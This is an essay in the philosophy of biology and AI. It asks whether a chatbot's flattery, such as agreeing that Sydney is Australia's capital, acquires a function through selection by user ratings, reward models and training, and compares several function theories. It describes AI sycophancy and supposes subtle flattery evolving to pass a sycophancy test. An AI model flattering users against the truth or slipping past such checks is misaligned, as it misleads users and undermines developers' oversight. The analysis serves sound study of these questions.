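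The argument applies well to models built from earlier models. Suppose a company tests a flattering model and a blunt one, users prefer the flattering one, and the company builds version 3 from it. If users had preferred the blunt one, the company would have built a different model from the blunt one, and version 3 would never have existed. So on Sober's view, users' preferences explain why the company now sells a model that flatters, but version 3 itself flatters because it was built from a model that did.

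Neander replied that selection is cumulative and affects which new traits can arise. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* gives an example in which organisms with one parent evolve from the gene sequence A1, B1, C1 to A2, B2, C2 by successive mutations. Each new sequence spreads through the population before the next mutation occurs. If only one organism in a thousand had A2, a mutation to B2 would have a one in a thousand chance of occurring in an organism with A2. Once selection has spread A2 to every organism, any mutation to B2 produces the combination. Neander therefore thinks that a full explanation of why an organism has the final sequence includes the earlier selection.

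A chatbot's flattery could develop in the same way. One version might learn to praise, the next to remember what its user is proud of, and the third to bring those subjects up unprompted. If the company built each version from the last because users liked it, their approval helps explain how the third model came to have all three habits. Defenders of Sober can still answer that this particular model could not have had a different ancestry.

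Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as the same individual. *What Selection Can and Cannot Explain* (2022) describes Sober's claim as about why an organism has its traits "rather than the very same individual having different traits". A child of other parents would plausibly be a different child. This is less clear for products, because a company may announce version 3 before deciding what to build it from. "Version 3 could have been blunter" sounds true even if that would have required a different parent model. If "version 3" refers to the company's next product, whatever it is built from, then users' preferences do explain why version 3 flatters.

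Sober's argument is about selection that determines which individuals come to exist, so it doesn't apply to selection among a model's replies during training. The model exists before that selection starts, and if blunt replies had scored higher, the same model would have ended up blunter.

Birch rejects Sober's argument for another reason. The argument assumes that a cause is relevant to why one thing happened and not another only if changing that cause alone would have produced the other outcome. But suppose a traveller cannot get from London to Paris because fallen leaves block the railway in London and drivers are on strike in Paris. Neither clearing the leaves alone nor ending the strike alone would have got the traveller to Paris, yet both the leaves and the strike help to explain why the traveller is in London and not in Paris.

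Birch prefers a test from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which involves imagining the most plausible way the other outcome could have occurred and identifying what would have had to be different. For version 3 to have corrected its users, its lineage would have needed different training. Users would probably also have had to dislike flattery, because otherwise the company would have dropped the blunter models before version 3. On this test, selection is relevant to why version 3 flatters.

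However, Millikan's definition may not need Birch's conclusion. It requires the link between the trait and its effect to be part of the explanation of why the item exists or why its family spread. Sober accepts that selection can explain why offspring exist and how many there are. If the company built version 3 because its parent's flattery won approval, that is part of why version 3 exists, whether or not it explains why version 3 flatters.

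### First instances and short lineages

The first chatbot to flatter had no flattering predecessor, so its tendency to flatter had no direct function. Individual phrases are an exception. People had long told one another "What a lovely poem", partly because it pleased the listener, and a model that learned the phrase from human writing copied it from uses that already had this effect.

Later instances of a trait can have a function even if the first did not, and they may appear very soon. Suppose a company launches a chatbot on ten servers and its flattery attracts so many users that the company adds ninety more. The ninety new copies exist partly because flattery in the first ten attracted users, while rival chatbots without the trait attracted fewer. On Millikan's definition, flattery seems to have a function in the new copies but not in the original ten, although all hundred contain the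 same weights. This is odd, but no odder than her view that the heart of a person's accidental double would have no function.

Short lineages mainly make it harder to tell whether a trait is there because of its past effects. A company's main product may have only a handful of successive versions. If two candidates differ in ten traits and the company builds on one of them, all ten of that candidate's traits become more common at once. Even if the company chose between two candidates at random each time, it would pick the more agreeable one three times in a row one time in eight.

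Gardner describes how to remove chance from Price's equation by averaging fitness over the possible outcomes. For example, two candidates might have agreeableness of 0.2 and 0.8, and only one will have descendants. The covariance between agreeableness and relative fitness is 0.3 if the more agreeable candidate wins and −0.3 if it loses. If a coin toss decides, the expected covariance is zero, whichever candidate actually wins. If users' approval gives the more agreeable candidate a 90% chance of winning, the expected covariance is 0.24.

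A single decision can therefore involve real selection for flattery, though an observer who sees only the result can't tell it from luck. The 0.24 could also come from coding skill, so the expected covariance doesn't identify the cause either. Chance would be easier to rule out in longer lineages, such as those of open models with dozens of generations, and easier still in training runs with thousands of scored replies.

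### Decisions between the effect and the copy

When users like a model, developers usually still have to decide what to build next. Even if that decision is free, it need not prevent the old model's effects from explaining why the new one exists. Everyday explanations often involve causes that work through someone's decision. For example, a bakery can close because its customers stopped coming, even though the owner decided to close it.

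Developers can also copy a trait because of an effect they haven't noticed. Suppose they always build on the version with the highest ratings and don't know that flattery is raising them. If the flattery had not pleased users, the ratings would have been lower and the developers would have chosen another version. The approval that flattery won therefore helps to explain why the trait was copied, even though the developers considered only ratings. This also answers a version of Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's worry. The developers have minds, but they don't need to distinguish flattery from skill for flattery to be selected for, because users respond to it. OpenAI's release of its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 fits part of this pattern, since the company cited users' good response and had no formal test for sycophancy.

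What the developers copy matters as much as why they copy it. Suppose a model's flattery earned its high ratings, but the developers credit a new memory feature. If they build the next version from this model's weights, they copy the flattery too, and its past success is still part of the reason it is there. If they move only the memory feature to a different model, they don't copy the flattery.

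Companies also consider more than one measure. Suppose they add a coding score to an approval score. One candidate has 70 for approval and 60 for coding, a total of 130. The other has 68 and 66, a total of 134, and wins. Flattery contributed three of the winner's approval points and a clearer layout contributed two. The winner would still have won by one point without the flattery, and by two without the clearer layout, but it would have lost without both. A test that removes one feature at a time would therefore wrongly dismiss both, as in Birch's example of the trains. Flattery can help explain why a model was copied even if the model would have been chosen without it.

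Flattery's past effects do not explain why it is there if developers choose a version for reasons that flattery did not affect, such as running costs. The same is true if they choose a version that no user has tried, only because they expect people to like it. That choice depends on a predicted effect, and a direct function needs a past one. But a prediction can depend on past effects. If developers use a reward model to pick the version, and that model was trained on ratings from people who liked an earlier chatbot's flattery, those people's approval of the earlier flattery helps to explain the choice. Whether the new flattery is also a copy of the old depends on how the company made the new version.

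## Which function the trait would have, and whether designers' intentions override it

Suppose a company has built each new version of its chatbot from the one that did best with users, and those earlier versions did well partly because they flattered users. On Millikan's theory, the newest version's flattery has a direct proper function. But flattery in the earlier versions had a chain of effects. The chatbot agreed with users, the agreement pleased them, pleased users gave high ratings and kept paying, and the company copied the version they liked. Any of these effects might be the flattery's function.

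### Near and remote effects

The same problem comes up in teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a mental state represents in terms of its function. When something small and dark moves past a toad, a state in its visual system makes it snap. Earlier toads with that state caught flies and got food. The state could represent a small, dark, moving thing, or a fly, or food. If the toad snaps at an inedible pellet, its state is correct on the first reading and mistaken on the other two. This "indeterminacy problem" has led many philosophers to doubt that such theories can succeed, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve it.

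*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes Neander's view that the toad's state represents small, dark, moving things, because its function is to respond to them. Millikan looks instead at what the rest of the animal needs from the state. Snapping at pellets doesn't feed a toad, so on her view the state represents food.

There is less need to choose one effect when the question is only about functions. Neander imagined a mutation that changed the haemoglobin of some antelopes. Their blood took up more oxygen, so they could live on higher ground and left more offspring. Each effect led to the next, and all of them can count as functions of the mutation. But the later effects also depend on the antelope's other organs, so an antelope with excellent haemoglobin can starve on a mountain without its blood having malfunctioned.

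The effects of flattery can come apart in the same way.

| Case | Agrees | Pleases a user | Gets a high rating | Keeps a subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot praises a poet who wanted criticism and cancels | Yes | No | No | No |
| It praises a delighted subscriber who never rates answers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A reward model gives its praise a high score during training | Yes | No | Yes | No |
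| It praises a delighted subscriber who rates it highly but cancels to save money | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last case, it would be odd to blame the flattery for the cancellation. Price, speed and rival products also affect whether people stay, so keeping subscribers is at most a remote function of flattery.

Getting the model copied is a worse candidate for flattery's function. On Millikan's definition, a function has to help explain the copying, and saying that earlier versions were copied because they were copied explains nothing. Every trait that helped a version succeed, including good spelling, would have this same function, so we would not learn what flattery in particular is for.

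Agreeing with the user is hardly an effect of a flattering reply, since it is part of what makes the reply flattering. The remaining candidates for flattery's function are pleasing users and getting high ratings, and the choice between them depends on how earlier versions of the model were selected. If people rated those versions, flattery got high ratings by pleasing them, so pleasing them is its more immediate function. If only a reward model scored the replies, flattery pleased nobody, and its function is to get high scores. If the company chose versions only by how often users returned, ratings played no part in the copying, so getting high ratings is not a function of flattery.

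### What has the function, and who benefits

A product and its parts can have different functions. The component that detects a user's opinion might have the function of tilting replies towards it, while the function of the flattering behaviour might be to please users and that of the whole product to keep subscribers. Similarly, a heart valve stops blood from flowing backwards, the heart pumps blood, and the circulatory system supplies the tissues with oxygen. But each item must itself meet the conditions for having a function, and a component that developed afresh in a distilled student model may have no ancestors.

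Separating these functions helps to locate faults. Suppose a user complains that their essay is too long, but the detector registers pride in its length, so the chatbot praises the length and annoys the user. In this case the detector has malfunctioned. If the detector had registered the user's opinion correctly, but the user disliked being agreed with, the flattery would still have failed to please, but no part of the chatbot would have been defective.

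None of these functions has to benefit anyone. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic chatbots left people less willing to repair their relationships, but the flattery could still have the function of pleasing users. The company might also lose money on every flattered user and still choose versions by users' ratings. Godfrey-Smith's 1994 definition of function does require an item to contribute to the fitness of a larger system that contains it. But fitness is about leaving descendants, and a chatbot can leave many while making its users worse off.

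### When the developer wants accuracy

Suppose the company's guidelines require the chatbot to correct mistakes. A user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot agrees and compliments the user's geography, which delights the user. The company has chosen the last four versions by their ratings, and replies like this one helped them get chosen.

On Millikan's theory, the developers' intention gives the chatbot a derived function of answering accurately, even if it rarely does so. The history gives its flattery a direct function of pleasing users. The reply about Sydney performs the second function but not the first. A reply that correctly named Canberra as the capital but annoyed the user would do the reverse.

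The developers' intention does not override the acquired function, because a direct proper function depends on why earlier items were copied. An intention can add a function immediately, but it removes an acquired one only if it leads the company to change what it copies. If the company writes stricter guidelines but still chooses versions by their ratings, the flattery keeps its function.

Engineers who try to fix a model's flattery by looking for a broken component may not find one, since the component that produces it is working as it did in the versions that users liked. They would do better to change the ratings or the way they choose versions.

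A chatbot's acquired function doesn't cancel the promises the company made about it. A customer who complains about a wrong answer is relying on those promises, so the complaint doesn't show that the company's purpose overrides the function the chatbot got from its ancestors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theories treat the norms that come with functions as descriptive rather than prescriptive. A lock pick has the function of opening locks without a key, but that doesn't entitle anyone to open a neighbour's door. Similarly, whether a company may sell a flattering chatbot depends on such things as its effects on users, the company's promises and the law.

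### Functions from design and use

Some accounts of artefacts avoid this conflict by leaving out copying. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes etiological accounts as well as accounts based on designers' intentions, users' practices and goals, or an artefact's role in a larger system.

The case that designers' intentions determine function is strongest for new inventions. An early zip that did not yet work was already for fastening edges, because its inventor wanted it to do that. Likewise, a new chatbot can be for answering questions before it has answered any. On this view, if nobody intended the chatbot to flatter, its flattery has no function, even after a hundred generations of copying, and the reply about Sydney is just a failure.

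The view is hard to apply to the inner parts of a neural network, because training produces them and engineers often don't know what they do. *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (Hurshman 2024) argues that these parts have no functions derived from intentions, since engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how they work. If so, an opinion detector that nobody had discovered would have no intended function, but it could still have a function based on its history, because the argument covers only functions that come from intentions.

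*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, replies to Hurshman with the example of Roman concrete. The concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing of these structures, but they wanted concrete that withstood the sea. The paper argues that the minerals had the function of forming the plates because this is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted.

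The paper calls functions of this kind "deployment functions". An AI system has a deployment function to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A component has the function of doing F if doing F contributes to one of the system's deployment functions. Neither definition refers to the system's history. If people use a chatbot for reassurance, its opinion detector can have the function of helping to reassure them, even in the first model ever made. But a detector that contributes nothing to accuracy has no deployment function if people use the chatbot only for accurate answers, even if many earlier versions of the detector helped flatter users.

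The main argument for this account is that it suits the people who study AI models. They usually want to know how a component helps or harms the tasks people now use the model for, even though it may have had a different role in training. They also don't need to know why a company chose one version over another, which outsiders can rarely find out.

But the account doesn't remove the conflict between accuracy and flattery. If the company deploys the chatbot for accuracy and many customers use it for reassurance, the chatbot has both functions. The reply about Sydney performs one function and fails to perform the other, much as it does on Millikan's theory.

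Malfunction is also harder to explain without history than it seems. The paper counts a component as malfunctioning when it fails to make its "characteristic contribution". Suppose a fault damages the opinion detector on one server before anyone uses that copy. This detector has never contributed to anything, so its characteristic contribution must be what intact copies do. Identifying those copies requires a way to group components into kinds, and common descent is the obvious one. Someone who wants to avoid appealing to history could group them by design or structure instead, but would then have to say how much damage a component can suffer and still belong to its kind.

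### Functions from training

Other philosophers still base functions on history, but on the history of a model's training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* lists *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (Butlin 2023) among the works that take this approach. On such accounts, a component that training favoured because it carried information about users' opinions would have the function of carrying that information, even if it had no ancestors in an earlier model.

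Goldstein and Levinstein hold that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing loss during training. They think it doesn't matter that training adjusts weights in a chosen direction while mutations are random, because both processes provide a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

On this account, agreeableness has different functions at different stages of training. During pretraining, a component that produces agreement lowers the loss by helping to predict text in which people agree. During training on human ratings, it helps to get high scores from a reward model. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that developers train chatbots to predict text and then "to tell people what they want to hear", a description that comes close to making flattery part of the goal. But the loss does not include subscriptions or return visits, so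 commercial success would add no further function.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish a model's "proximate" function, predicting the next token, from its "ultimate" functions, the broader goals it serves by predicting tokens. They argue that training on human feedback can create ultimate functions that concern the world. If raters reward true answers, the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and it fails to perform that function when it produces a false one.

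Raters can also reward agreement, as they did in the data that Sharma and colleagues analysed. If the model's function depends on the instructions developers give to raters, its function is to give true answers, and a preference for agreement is just noise in the ratings. But if it depends on what the ratings actually reward, the model also has the function of agreeing. Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasise both the explicit norms that raters follow and the rewards that drive learning, so their argument could support either answer. The second seems to fit their appeal to learning better, since the instructions change the weights only through the rewards.

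Training-based accounts also differ from Millikan's about distilled models. Suppose human feedback gave a teacher model the function of producing true statements, and a student model was then rewarded only for matching the teacher's outputs, whether or not they were true. On a training-based account, the student's function of producing true statements would seem to need another source. Millikan's theory allows the student's behaviour to have the same function as the behaviour it was copied from.

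The accounts give different verdicts on the reply about Sydney.

| Account | Function of the agreeableness | Verdict on the reply | Copying between models needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Pleasing users | The flattery succeeds, but the product fails to be accurate | No, but earlier instances must have been copied |
| Designers' intentions | None | The product fails | No |
| Deployment functions | Reassurance, if people use the product for that | It succeeds at reassurance and fails at accuracy | No |
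| Goldstein and Levinstein | Reducing the loss, for example by getting high scores | It does what training favoured, if such replies scored well | No |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Agreeing, if the ratings set the standard | It fails at truth, and may succeed at agreement | No |

In the first row, the earlier instances could be replies within one training run.

### When developers select against flattery

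If the company starts choosing its least flattering versions, the flattery that remains still has a history of pleasing users. Millikan's and Neander's definitions set no limit on how old the selection can be, so flattery could keep its function indefinitely. Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory counts only recent selection. On his definition, an item has the function of doing something if it exists partly because earlier members of its family were recently selected for doing it.

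The penguin's flippers are one reason for this limit. Griffiths gives another, which Schwartz (1999) reports in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*. Without the limit, vestigial traits would keep the functions they once had, but biologists consider these traits functionless.

Godfrey-Smith's definition does not fix how many choices count as "recent", and the number can affect whether a trait has a function. Suppose the company chose versions 2, 3 and 4 of its chatbot because they pleased users by flattering them, and chose versions 5 and 6 because they flattered less. If only the last two choices count, version 5's flattery still has the function of pleasing users, because the choice of version 4 favoured it, but version 6's flattery does not. If the last four count, version 6's flattery keeps the function, because the choices of versions 3 and 4 favoured it.

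Griffiths proposed that the relevant period has to be long enough for a useless trait to shrink noticeably, given how often variants arise. If retraining produces blunter candidates every time, a few versions may be enough. If the company copies the weights behind flattery unchanged from version to version, blunter variants hardly ever arise, and the period could be much longer. Flattery might therefore lose its function quickly in a line of retrained models and slowly in a line of lightly fine-tuned ones.

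Schwartz's main objection to modern history theories is that a useful trait may not have been under recent selection. For example, if the company had no blunter candidate models to choose from, flattery would eventually lose its function on these theories, even if users enjoyed it as much as ever.

Selection may also have preserved the trait because the weights that produce it do something else. Schwartz describes experiments in which researchers disabled a gene called Syk in mice to study its role in immune cells. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene also helps blood vessels develop. Likewise, developers might remove the weights behind flattery and find that the model no longer follows instructions. They would then keep those weights so that the model follows instructions, and the flattery would survive even if it had not recently been selected for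 pleasing anyone.

Godfrey-Smith accepted that if many traits persist through inertia, many claims about their functions are false. Schwartz objects that biologists could then almost never be confident that an organ has the function it seems to have. He proposes instead that a trait has a function if selection favoured it for some effect at any time in the past and that effect has recently contributed to survival and reproduction. On this view, flattery that all candidate models share would keep its function as long as it still helped the product survive and leave successors by pleasing users.

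Schwartz's account is harder to apply when developers are trying to remove the trait. Suppose flattery gains a candidate three points for user approval but loses it five on a test for sycophancy, lowering its total by two. Flattery keeps its function if only the approval counts, but loses it if flattery must improve the candidate's chances overall. The same difficulty would arise for ChatGPT, since OpenAI continued to value return visits after it began testing for sycophancy.

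Selecting against flattery could also give the remaining flattery a new function. If the test catches only obvious praise, versions that flatter subtly will pass, and the company will build on them. After several rounds, the subtlety could have the function of getting past the test, as a moth's colouring has the function of hiding it from birds. This could happen without any developer or model aiming at it.

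### Representation, desire and intention

An acquired function would not by itself show that a chatbot represents its users, since a heart has a function but represents nothing. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that teleosemantics assumes an organised system in which a later component uses the state that is said to represent something. The opinion detector is therefore a better candidate for a representation than flattery as a whole, because other parts of the network could use its output to shape the reply.

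Researchers could test whether they do. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment on a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program used the model's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Researchers could similarly edit the output of a chatbot's detector to register the opposite opinion, and see whether the reply changed sides.

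Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a match between internal states and the world amounts to representation only if the system uses the match in a way that explains its success at some task. The match may also be a by-product of a closer match with something else. For example, the detector might seem to follow users' beliefs when it follows the words they use.

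Suppose a user writes sarcastically, "Oh sure, Sydney is the capital", and the chatbot agrees. The detector has misrepresented this user if its function is to register what users believe, but not if its function is only to register what they write. This is the problem of the toad and the pellet again, and knowing that the flattery's function is to please users doesn't solve it.

The words of a compliment can have meaning even if the model has no opinion about the poem it praises. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that language models are sources of mental content but argues that their outputs are meaningful because they draw on an existing language. "Your poem is wonderful" means that the poem is wonderful, whatever the model's history, so the sentence can be false and still serve the flattery's function.

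A trait can have the function of pleasing users without the model wanting to please them. A flower's colour has the function of attracting bees, but the flower doesn't want anything. Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they found the evidence from 2024 models suggestive but inconclusive. A useful test would be to see what a chatbot does when flattery stops pleasing the user. If it tried jokes, then frankness, and settled on whatever worked, a desire to please would be a more plausible explanation. If it kept flattering, the history of the trait would explain its behaviour well enough.

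An intention to flatter requires still more, because the model would have to choose flattery as a means to something. A chatbot could flatter because flattery helped its ancestors succeed, without planning to. It could also plan to flatter without that history, for example when a user asks for help winning over a vain employer and it works out which compliments to put in the email.
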